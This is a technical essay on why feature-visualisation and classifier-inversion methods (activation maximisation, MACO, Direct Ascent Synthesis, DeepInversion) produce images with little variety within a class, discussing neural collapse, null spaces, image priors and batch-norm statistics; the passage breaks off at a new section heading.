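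Starting images made of random noise usually vary little along the directions that separate one facet of a class from another. When each colour value gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the shift along any fixed direction in image space also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If two facets differ by 0.1 in every colour value of an image 224 pixels square, the distance between them is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the experiments of Erhan and colleagues, has a standard deviation of 0.29, so it typically moves the start less than 1% of the way from one facet to the other. Two such starts differ in nearly every pixel, but both are grey static and neither is much closer to a facade than to an interior.

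Nguyen and colleagues examined the basins of a real classifier in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. They took two training photographs from different clusters within a class, made eight intermediate blends, and ran activation maximisation from each image in the series. The searches often settled on one facet or the other instead of a mixture. For "ostrich", the results showed either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain. The class score apparently has something like a valley between these facets, as in the one-dimensional example.

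But the starting image did not always determine the facet. Searches that began at or near a photograph of a distant fisherman produced a close-up of a fishing reel, and those that began with stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that whole peppers might have a much larger basin and steeper gradients because they are so common, or that the classifier might never have associated the stuffing with the class. The one-dimensional example gives some reason to doubt that frequency alone would be enough to explain the result, though a deep network's basins need not follow the density of its training data so neatly.

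The search method also affects the basins. Some methods precondition the gradient, which means transforming it before each step, for example by damping its high frequencies. *Feature Visualization* points out that this can stretch or shrink the basins but doesn't move the peaks. Two methods with the same objective and starting image can therefore return different pictures.

### Many peaks and unrecognisable images

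A deep network's score has far more than two peaks, so even small differences between starts may produce different images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) give good evidence of this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They ran gradient ascent, with a penalty on the squared norm, from the average ImageNet image plus noise with a standard deviation of only 1/255 of the colour range. Different draws of this noise led to different local optima for the same class.

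In their main result, gradient ascent without a penalty reached 99.99% confidence in the target class with mostly unrecognisable images, known as fooling images. The penalty made the images somewhat more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to about 98.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images without gradients. An evolutionary algorithm randomly altered images and kept the best one so far for each class. On a classifier of handwritten digits, changing individual pixels took fewer than 50 generations to produce static images for all ten digits, each classified as the intended digit with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. A second version evolved small networks that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repeated patterns. Its median confidence on ImageNet reached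 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the 86.7% for real photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

Separate runs evolved different kinds of image for the same group of related classes, such as lizards. Nguyen and colleagues inferred from this that there are many ways to fool one network for each class. But for the digits 9, 6 and 2, independent runs converged on similar designs. Many images also repeated one element many times. Removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so maximising the score can also favour repetition within a single image.

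Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy. The two-pixel classifier likewise assigns (2.30, 1000) to the target class with 99% confidence, even if no real image has a second pixel near 1000.

The many local optima weaken the part of premise 3 that says all starts from a narrow region share one basin. They do not affect the claims that the objective scores each image separately and that the best set consists of copies. The search can also find many optima without covering the class, since ten different patterns of static for "cinema" include neither a facade nor an interior.

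Vrabel and colleagues question whether a class score has separate peaks. They use "mode" for any single input with a very low cross-entropy for its class, which is not the same as a facet. They took 5,000 pairs of real ImageNet photographs, each pair from one class, and measured the loss along the straight line between the two images. The highest loss on each line had a median of 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of about 17% for the class. When they replaced one photograph in each pair with an adversarial image, a picture from another class with small changes that fool the classifier, the median rose to 5.99, or a probability of about 0.25%.

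Vrabel and colleagues found a way around these barriers. They took the point on the line with the highest loss, adjusted it until its loss was low, and connected it to both ends, repeating the process where necessary. In every case they tested, this produced a path on which the loss stayed low, even between two synthetic images of the class "golf ball", one of which partly resembled a golf ball while the other contained only high-frequency patterns. They conclude that a class has a continuum of optimal inputs. They conjecture that this is a general effect of high-dimensional geometry, but their proof sketch covers only untrained networks and relies on an independence assumption that they call unrealistic.

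The two-pixel classifier without a penalty behaves the same way, because p stays at 0.99 along the whole line from (2.30, 3) to (2.30, −3). When confidence is the only objective, the search may therefore end on something closer to a plateau than a peak, at a point that depends on where it started. A penalty tilts the plateau and can create a single highest point, which is one reason runs with strong regularisation can produce the same pattern even though the classifier accepts an enormous range of images.

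Newer measurements suggest that restarts often differ only in detail. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six parallel runs per class with the same initial noise and settings. The images were similar but not identical, even with fixed random seeds. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) targeted the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, instead of a class. Restarts differed in final activation and even more in how clear the image was, but all the solutions were face-like. Rounding differences in the calculations were enough to make runs with identical seeds diverge.

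A weaker form of premise 3 fits these results better, namely that starts from a narrow region may lead to many different optima, but these tend to belong to the same facet. There is still little evidence for this version, because one of the two experiments kept the starting image fixed and the other did not involve a classifier. Neither shows how often ordinary random starts reach a second facet of a class that has one.

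Choosing among restarts by score, as Erhan and colleagues did, can also remove variety that the search found. In the two-facet example with widely spread starts, 44% of single runs reach the smaller facet, but the highest-scoring of nine runs reaches the larger facet 99.9% of the time. In the TRIBE v2 experiment, the cleanest face did not have the highest activation, and the recommendation there is to inspect all restarts before choosing a representative image.

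## What a classifier keeps and discards about variation within a class

When every run for "cinema" returns a facade, the search may have missed interiors that the classifier would score just as highly, and a better search could find them. But some of the variation within a class leaves no trace in a classifier's outputs, and a search that relies on those outputs alone cannot recover it. Bayes' rule separates the two cases:

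p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y).

A classifier estimates only p(y|x). The variety of real images in the class also depends on p(x), how common each image is overall, which ordinary training does not require the classifier to estimate.

### A label that depends on one variable

Suppose each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the label depends only on x₁. In photographs of coins, for example, x₁ could be the coin's design and x₂ the background. One dataset has the same background throughout. Another has a thousand backgrounds, all equally common for every coin. A classifier that computes p(y|x₁) is ideal for both datasets, yet each class in the second has about 10 bits more variety (log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97). The class-conditional distribution splits into two factors:

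p(x₁, x₂|y) = p(x₁|y) · p(x₂|x₁).

The second factor does not involve y, so it comes entirely from p(x). A search can still return images with varied backgrounds, for instance by leaving some of the starting noise in place. But it would return the same backgrounds for both datasets, so they cannot match both.

Real networks only approximate the ideal classifier. If x₂ is always 0 in training, the first-layer weights on x₂ receive no gradient and, without a penalty on their size, keep their random initial values. A search may then settle on a value of x₂ that has nothing to do with the data. A network can also memorise individual examples, and its weights then hold more information than the ideal function requires.

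The argument is weaker for facets that the classifier needs. A network has to respond to both facades and interiors to label both as "cinema", but it does not need to store how common each is. If it gives typical images of either facet a probability of 0.99, its outputs are the same whether facades make up half of all cinema photographs or nine tenths. A thorough search could therefore find both facets but not their proportions.

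### Neural collapse

Networks may also lose variation in their training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last-layer features of training images from one class gather near a single point. They called this neural collapse. The term describes a classifier's internal features, not a set of generated samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also distinguishes it from model collapse, in which generative models deteriorate as their own output is fed back into them.

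Let h(x) be the features that the last layer turns into logits, Wh(x) + b. Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network on each of seven image datasets and continued long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. They measured

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks the pseudoinverse and C is the number of classes. This ratio fell towards zero as training went on. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes. The weight vector of each class also lined up with the class mean, so the network ended up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

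If a facade and an interior had exactly the same last-layer features, they would have the same logits, and the class score could not favour either. Complete collapse would therefore not force a search to repeat one facet. However, the last layer could not be used to tell facets apart, so a term that rewarded differences between last-layer features would give no reward for generating both a facade and an interior.

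It is less clear how early in the network variation within a class shrinks. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured every hidden layer of interest in three networks, using training images from five datasets. Variation within classes fell steadily over the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving apart through the remaining layers. CIFAR-100 was an exception, where within-class variation did not drop significantly over training. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, ran a smaller test on a network with three hidden layers. The last layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. The two results are compatible, since all three layers may count as shallow. According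 to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest features usually vary less within a class than intermediate ones, but do not collapse exactly.

Hui and colleagues also compared training images with unseen test images. They trained networks until the loss was close to zero and divided the variance within classes by the variance between class means. The ratio became very small on most training sets but did not become negligible on test images in any setting. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the ratio fell on test images and rose on training images.

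There is some disagreement about whether collapse occurs on test images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, mention that Galanti and colleagues found it there in 2021. Hui and colleagues reply that collapse should mean convergence to single points at any fixed training set size, and that the earlier results do not show this. For image synthesis, results on test images are probably a better guide than results on training images, because a synthesised image is not a training image either, though it may differ greatly from both kinds.

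### Detail that survives in the last hidden layer

Hui and colleagues describe what information complete collapse on unseen images would discard. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, and maps every image to one of two points. A classifier working from those points could then identify at most 20% of the original ten kinds correctly, because five kinds share each point.

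Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs, such as "airplane" with "dog", and trained a ResNet-18 network on the five new labels. The features formed five tight clusters, as expected under neural collapse. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes, and these were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

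To measure how much detail remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the features to two dimensions and split each of the five clusters in two with a standard clustering algorithm. They then trained a new linear classifier on the original features, using the ten groups as labels. It reached over 93% accuracy on the ten original classes of the test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the features had collapsed completely to five points, accuracy could not have exceeded 50%. The remaining variation was small compared with the distances between clusters, but it was structured enough to recover the missing labels.

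This is strong evidence that a collapsed layer contains more than the label. However, the merged classes are unusually easy to separate because aeroplanes and dogs have little in common. Natural facets, such as two breeds of dog under one label, could leave a weaker trace. Detail can also shrink with longer training while remaining readable. In another experiment by Hui and colleagues, networks first learned coarse labels, such as "animals" and "objects", and then trained further on finer ones. Those whose features had collapsed more after the first stage were less accurate after the second.

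Detail in the features may not affect the class score. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 features, which a matrix with one row per class reduces to five logits in the merged task. If the difference between two feature vectors is perpendicular to all five rows, their logits are identical. This is one reason methods that recover facets look for clusters in hidden layers rather than in the logits.

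### Different images with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that shows exactly what the logits leave out. It is invertible, so one can reconstruct every image perfectly from the numbers in the final layer. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers serve as the logits and the rest are not used for classification. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

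Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the unused outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. They could pair almost any visual content with any set of 1,000 class probabilities. A gradient search had roughly the same effect in ResNet-152, a conventional, non-invertible network. They call this excessive invariance because the output stays the same when the content people would use to name the class changes.

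In the coin example, a classifier ignores the background because it is irrelevant, but a classifier with excessive invariance also ignores relevant content. Suppose x₂ predicted the label as well as x₁ does. A classifier using x₁ alone would already have the lowest possible cross-entropy, so training would not push it to use x₂ as well. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to cross-entropy for this reason. To fix it, they add a second classifier that is trained to predict the class from the unused numbers, and they train the main network to make that prediction fail.

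In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested such invariances on people. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from white noise and used gradient descent to match its activations to those of the natural image. They accepted the result only if the network assigned it to the same class as the natural image.

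People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised those from early stages fairly well, but their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%) for those from the latest stages of standard image networks. Many of these looked like noise, yet the networks still classified them as accurately as the natural images.

If two inputs produce identical activations at one stage of a feedforward network, they produce identical activations at every later stage, so later stages cannot recover detail that an earlier stage discarded. The set of exact metamers for an image, meaning the inputs that produce the same activations as the image at a given stage, can therefore grow with depth but never shrink.

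Some networks are trained without class labels to give similar features to different crops of the same photograph. Their late-stage metamers were also unrecognisable to people, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause of invariances that people do not share. How well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of whether people would recognise it, so some of the discarded variation appears to be specific to each network rather than required by the task.

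### Sampling from a null space

A weight matrix that turns many numbers into fewer must give some different inputs the same output. Its null space contains every vector n for which Wn = 0, and adding such a vector changes nothing:

W(x + n) = Wx + Wn = Wx.

For W = (1, 1), the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1), so the inputs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (−96, 100) all give 4. A one-layer classifier for MNIST handwritten digits reduces 784 pixels to ten logits, so its null space has at least 774 dimensions.

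Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, use this to generate inputs without climbing a class score. Their backward algorithm works through a fully connected network from the output to the pixels:

1. Choose the output probabilities, take their logarithms and subtract the mean. With 0.91 for the digit 7 and 0.01 for each of the others, this gives 4.06 for the 7 and −0.45 for the rest.
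2. Undo the layer's activation function, which must be one-to-one.
3. Subtract the layer's constant terms and multiply by the pseudoinverse of its weight matrix. Without rounding or truncation, this gives the smallest input that produces the required values, if one exists.
4. Add a random vector from the matrix's null space.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer, then run the finished image forward to check the result.

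Very small singular values make the third step unstable because the pseudoinverse divides by them. The algorithm sets values below a chosen limit to zero, so the inverse is approximate and the final check is necessary.

Pattichis and colleagues applied the algorithm to networks with one, two and six layers, which classified 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9% of validation digits correctly. Every generated image they show received a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. Images from the one-layer network somewhat resembled digits, but those from the deeper networks looked random. A separate method, which solves for the input using a root-finding algorithm with a random start, also gave random-looking images for two transformer networks, even though one was 99.8% accurate.

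The evidence does not fully support the claim that the backward algorithm generates all possible inputs for a given output. The first step picks only one of the many sets of logits that give the chosen probabilities, and the experiments do not measure how many of the possible inputs the algorithm generates. More importantly for mode collapse, the algorithm can produce endless different images for one digit without covering the ways people write it.

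Two real sevens may also differ mainly along directions in the null space, for instance in slant or thickness, but a random vector in this 774-dimensional space will almost never resemble such a change. Moving in either direction leaves the logits of a one-layer classifier the same, so they can't be used to tell which change is plausible. That information has to come from p(x), which some methods model with a learned prior.

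### Images from an adversarially robust classifier

Adversarial training changes which variation a classifier ignores. Instead of the average loss on the training images, it minimises

E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)],

where L is the loss and δ is the most damaging change to the image within a small limit. The classifier thus learns to keep its answer when an attacker alters the pixels slightly.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* that gradient ascent on a robust classifier can produce recognisable objects without a separate image generator. They used a standard ResNet-50 architecture and changed the image to reduce the cross-entropy loss for the target class. For ImageNet, they took 60 steps and kept the image within a distance of 40 from the starting image. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so producing recognisable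 images did not require high accuracy.

The robust classifier's samples had an Inception Score of 259.0 on ImageNet, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading GAN, and 331.9 for real images. Their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too. Since the Inception Score does not measure variety within a class, the evidence for diversity consists mainly of sample images. The samples they chose to illustrate diversity came from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, including a "dog" class that combines 118 of the original classes.

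In the metamer experiments, Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. A smoothness penalty on an ordinary network brought a smaller improvement, and many late-stage metamers remained hard to recognise. Training a network to ignore every small change may also make it ignore some that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robust classifiers can be more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

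The features a network learns also depend on the classes it has to separate. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to distinguish only horses from zebras, it seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and using it to turn images of zebras into horses failed. They expect richer classification tasks to make a network learn more detail.

Much of the variety in their ImageNet samples probably came from the starting images. They drew each one from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real images in the target class, computed at a quarter of the final resolution in each direction. They did not repeat the experiment starting from class-independent noise, which would have shown how much variety the classifier can produce without these statistics.

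The distance limit indicates roughly how much of a starting image remains. With colour values between 0 and 1, a distance of 40 over 150,528 values allows a typical change of about 0.10 per value. Two starting images more than 80 apart cannot end at the same image, whatever the classifier. For CIFAR-10's much smaller images, the limit of 30 allows a typical change of about 0.54 per value, so the starting image restricts the result far less.

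In the earlier one-dimensional example, 70% of a class lies around 3 and 30% around −3, giving a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 2.93. If the starts follow a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, about 68% of runs climb to the larger facet and 32% to the smaller, close to the true proportions. Narrow noise around zero sent nearly every run to the larger facet, with exactly the same class score. The improvement comes from statistics of the real images, which are not available with only the classifier.

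A single normal distribution still blurs separate facets of a class together, and many of its samples fall between them. Santurkar and colleagues suggest using a mixture of normal distributions for each class to capture more of the modes.

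## How image priors and regularisers narrow or widen the results

A classifier lacks information about which images are plausible. Learned generators and denoisers can supply it, but the simplest methods use hand-written assumptions, for example that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

An image prior can enter the search as a penalty or through a parameterisation. A penalty changes the objective, which moves its peaks. A parameterisation describes the same images with different numbers, such as the strengths of waves instead of pixel values. Like preconditioning, it leaves the peaks where they are but can change which peak a run reaches.

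The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows both effects. With a logit of 2u and half the squared norm as the penalty, the objective has a single peak at (2, 0). If we also subtract (u − v)²/2, which penalises the difference between the two neighbouring pixels, the peak moves to (1.33, 0.67), and every run ends there instead.

Without either penalty, the image can be rewritten as u = 3m + d and v = 3m − d, where m controls the shared brightness and d the contrast. Every image still has exactly one pair (m, d), so this excludes no images. But a gradient step in m and d now raises v by 0.8 for every 1 it adds to u. A run from (0, 0) that stops at a probability of 99% therefore ends at (2.30, 1.84) instead of (2.30, 0), and the classifier gives both images the same score. Runs from (0, 3) and (0, −3) still end six apart. With both penalties restored, the new coordinates do not change where the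 runs end, because the objective has only one peak.

### Smoothness penalties and random shifts

Penalising the squared norm, as in the two-pixel example, erases anything in the starting image that does not affect the classifier's output. Total variation penalises only the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it suppresses fine noise but does not constrain overall brightness.

Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* points out that it amounts to a squared penalty on each wave in the image, weighted more heavily at higher frequencies. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps about 29% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every four pixels, and 99% in stripes that repeat every 40. After ten such blurs, with no gradient to restore them, the coarse stripes keep 88% of their contrast and the fine ones almost none. Blurring also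 removes real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, is slightly better.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues alternated one step that raised the class score with 100 iterations that lowered total variation. Judging by eye, they found that lowering total variation alone worked as well as combining it with random shifts. They also noticed that images from earlier methods had nearly the same background colours across classes. This suggests that the priors, or the shared starting points, determined much of what the classifier did not constrain.

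A smoothness penalty should therefore reduce the measured difference between runs, but much of what it removes is leftover noise. It can also reduce real variety by favouring one facet of a class over another. Suppose a cinema facade against a plain night sky and a cinema hall with hundreds of seats have equal class scores. The hall has more edges, so a total variation penalty leaves the facade with the higher overall score, although facades may be no more typical of cinemas.

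Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale work differently. Instead of s(x), the search maximises the average score over transformed copies of the image,

E_τ[s(τ(x))],

where τ is a random transformation. For a linear score, a random shift has the effect of averaging the weights over neighbouring positions. If the weights along a row alternate between +1 and −1, and the image moves by zero or one pixel with equal probability, the average weight is zero everywhere and fine stripes gain nothing. If the weights instead come in blocks of ten, only the weight at the edge of each block disappears. Shifts thus favour patterns that survive a small movement.

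*Feature Visualization* used random shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes of scale of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, followed by a second, smaller shift. The average score over these transformations is still a score for one image, so it does not reward differences between images. The random draws can send two runs with the same starting image along different paths, but whether the runs reach different facets depends on the basins of attraction.

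### Repetition within an image

A smooth image can still contain a dozen bird heads. Nguyen and colleagues explain that each gradient step on an "ostrich" score both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new fragments elsewhere, without separating the two effects. They observed that very strong smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the middle, so their remedy, centre-biased regularisation, generates this object first and then sharpens it, giving the central pixels more updates on average than the edges.

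Updating the centre of the image more than the edges produced far fewer duplicated fragments, though it does not guarantee a single object. The unequal updates do not change where the objective has its maxima, so the benefit presumably depends on stopping before the edges are optimised as fully as the centre. The method also favours images with a central object. Most ImageNet photographs have one, but a flock of distant ostriches is also a real facet of the ostrich class, and a search that concentrates on the centre seems less likely to find it. The method may therefore reduce variety between images as well as repetition within them.

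### Fourier coordinates and fixed magnitudes

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. *Feature Visualization* ran gradient ascent on the wave coefficients, scaled so that all frequencies had equal energy, and also transformed the colours to remove the correlations in the training images. The pictures looked better and developed faster than those from gradient ascent on the pixels themselves.

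It is unclear whether the Fourier coordinates only speed up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same results. But with all other regularisers switched off, the Fourier coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that they lead to different local peaks. They could also widen the set of starting points, because equal noise in the scaled coefficients gives images that differ in their broad areas of light and dark, whereas pixel noise looks like the same grey static from a distance. *Feature Visualization* compares image quality and does not test this possibility.

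Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, fixed the magnitudes and optimised only the phases. They wanted to visualise large modern networks, where ordinary Fourier ascent fails. On a vision transformer, its images had much more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs did. Their method, MACO, works as follows:

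1. Compute the average magnitude of each wave over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet. This is necessary only once.
2. Combine these magnitudes with a set of phases and transform the result into an image.
3. Take random crops of the image, averaging about 25% of it, and add a little noise.
4. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the phases, and change only the phases.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 256 steps in their experiments.

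Fixing the magnitudes, unlike changing coordinates, excludes most images and can therefore change the optimum. For an image of two pixels, the magnitudes are |u + v| and |u − v|. If they must be 3 and 1, only four images remain: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Of these, the two-pixel classifier gives (2, 1) the highest score.

Larger images have many free phases, so their objects can take almost any shape and position. But the formula gives every image the same total energy and fixes the magnitude of the zero-frequency wave, which sets the average brightness. Taken literally, it cannot give a cinema at night and a cinema at noon their natural difference in brightness. It narrows the colours and contrasts of the results more than their layout.

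Fel and colleagues compared 500 images per method, each made for an ImageNet class. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, MACO had an FID of 230.7, compared with 250.3 for ordinary Fourier ascent and 247.1 for pixel ascent. It also did better on two other networks, and other classifiers recognised its images more often. For example, VGG16 correctly labelled 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, but only 20% of the Fourier images.

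In one study, 174 participants predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more strongly. Those who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen Fourier images, and the Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no visualisations. This is good evidence that MACO images are more informative, but neither the study nor the scores isolate variety within a class. FID combines fidelity with diversity, and the other measures assess images one at a time.

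Removing the transparency mask made little difference, but then removing the random crops and noise as well raised the logit from 5.05 to 11.7 and again made the images less natural, worsening the FID from 208.1 to 324.5. Fel and colleagues warn that the magnitude constraint also has a drawback, since showing a network's reliance on misleading features may require images with an unnatural spectrum.

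### Building an image at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, add up layers of different resolutions:

x = 1/2 + 1/2 · tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)).

Here P_r is an image of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224, and tanh keeps the colours within bounds. The search changes all the layers at once. The sum is a parameterisation that excludes no images, because the 224-pixel layer alone could produce any image.

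Optimising an image through coarse pixels favours broad changes because each coarse pixel sums the gradients of all the fine pixels under it. In the one-pixel layer, that pixel covers 50,176 positions. If the gradient has the same small value at every position, the sum is 50,176 times that value. If the signs are random, the sum is typically only 224 times that value in size. A consistent change in brightness therefore gets a far larger step than noise.

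Fort and Whitaker applied this multi-resolution method to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so the score was the similarity between an image and a text prompt instead of a class output. They used 100 steps, with shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. Plain pixel ascent produced noise-like patterns. Adding random transformations and using several models gave the images some structure, and the layers at different resolutions made them coherent. But *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports interpretable images from an ordinary CLIP model with 32 randomly altered views per step, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires many resolutions.

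The evidence for diversity is slight. Fort and Whitaker show four images for each of two prompts, a volcanic eruption in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night. They report that lighting, perspective and details vary, while the shape of the plume and the architectural motifs stay consistent. One would expect this if separate runs found variants of a single facet. But eight images without a diversity score are not enough to tell whether they did, and detailed prompts like these leave less room for variety than a class such as "cinema".

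### DeepInversion

The methods so far rely on assumptions about images in general. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) takes its prior from the classifier itself. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of activations during training using the mean and variance of the current batch. These layers also keep running averages of both statistics for use after training. A trained network therefore stores a rough summary of how its training images activated each of these layers.

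Their method, DeepInversion, starts from Gaussian noise and optimises a whole batch of images to match this summary. It minimises

L(x, y) + α_tv R_TV(x) + α_2 ‖x‖ + α_f R_feature(x),

where L is the classification loss, R_TV is the total variation and the α's are weights. The new term is

R_feature(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖.

For each layer l, μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the channel means and variances over the synthetic batch. The stored values, m_l and v_l, cover the whole training set and are not separated by class.

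Yin and colleagues tested the images by using them to train a student network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the student's accuracy on real images as they added terms to the loss.

| Terms in the loss | VGG-11 teacher and student | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| Plus norm and total variation | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| Plus batch statistics (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 91.43% |
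| Plus teacher-student disagreement | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| Accuracy of the teacher | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The batch statistics made by far the largest difference. In a separate test with VGG-11, statistics computed from 100 real images worked almost as well as the stored averages, with an accuracy of 83.64% compared with 84.44%.

On ImageNet, using the batch statistics raised the Inception Score from 6.2 to 60.6, and the share of images made from a ResNet-50 that VGG-11 recognised from 6.7% to 80.1%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.26% for its teacher. The images also helped a classifier learn new classes without forgetting old ones. After 200 bird species were added to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, average accuracy on the two datasets was 67.61%, close to the 69.12% obtained with real images of the old classes.

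These results show that the images are useful, but not that each class is varied. Yin and colleagues list similar colours and backgrounds among the method's limitations and suggest two causes. The classifier may keep the details that identify an object but reduce its surroundings to, say, green for grass. The Gaussian starting noise may also lead to "unimodal behaviors". Partly to increase diversity, they generated about half the images for their largest transfer experiment in two stages, at 112 and then 224 pixels, and the rest at full resolution.

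### Variety from disagreement

Adaptive DeepInversion adds a term that depends on the student. Let p_T and p_S be the class probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to an image, and let M be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

JS(p_T, p_S) = ½ KL(p_T, M) + ½ KL(p_S, M),

where KL(p, M) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / M_j). The method adds 1 − JS to the loss, with a weight, so images on which the two networks disagree have a lower loss. If both give the same probabilities, JS is 0. If the teacher gives (1, 0) and the student (0.5, 0.5), M is (0.75, 0.25) and JS is about 0.22. The classification loss still requires the teacher to recognise the target class.

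Suppose the first batch for "cinema" contains only facades. After training on them, the student's predictions match the teacher's on facades but may still differ on interiors. If so, interiors have the lower loss, and the next batch can move towards them. This advantage disappears once the student has learned interiors too.

The variety arises between rounds. Within a round, the disagreement term compares the same teacher and student on every image, so it doesn't reward an image for differing from others in the batch. A disagreement also doesn't have to involve a missing facet, since the student may fail on an odd texture that the teacher accepts.

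As the table shows, the extra term raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also used synthetic images to retrain an ImageNet network after removing half of its filters. Accuracy was 55.9% with DeepInversion and 60.7% with the adaptive version. But the adaptive set added at least 24,000 images to the original 165,000, so some of the gain may come from having more images rather than better ones.

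More direct evidence of diversity comes from one ImageNet class, "hand-held computer". Over two rounds of competition, the images spread over a wider area of feature space and began to show hands holding the devices, which looks like a new facet. But the features came from a ResNet-50, the same type of network that generated the images, and one class is too few to tell how often the method finds missing facets.

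### Why matching statistics does not force images to differ

A batch of identical images can still match the variance stored in a batch normalisation layer, because the layer pools each channel's values over all positions as well as all images. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, and that facades activate it at +1 and interiors at −1. A batch of identical images matches both statistics if each image is half facade and half interior.

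| Batch of ten images | Mean | Variance | Statistics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten facades | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nine facades and one interior | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Five facades and five interiors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten copies of an image that is half facade, half interior | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss does penalise a batch of nothing but facades. However, it cannot distinguish a varied batch from ten copies of one collage, because the pooled variance is the sum of two parts:

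pooled variance = average variance within images + variance between the images' means.

All the variance lies between images in the batch with five of each, and within images in the batch of collages. The constraint fixes only the total variance, so a batch can satisfy it without any difference between images.

Other classes can also supply the missing variance. If a batch contains ten cinemas, all facades with a value of +1, and ten libraries with a value of −1, the pooled mean is 0 and the variance is 1, even if every cinema is identical. Real networks have many channels and layers, which will rule out some collages, but each layer still constrains only the pooled values.

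### Relaxing the statistics

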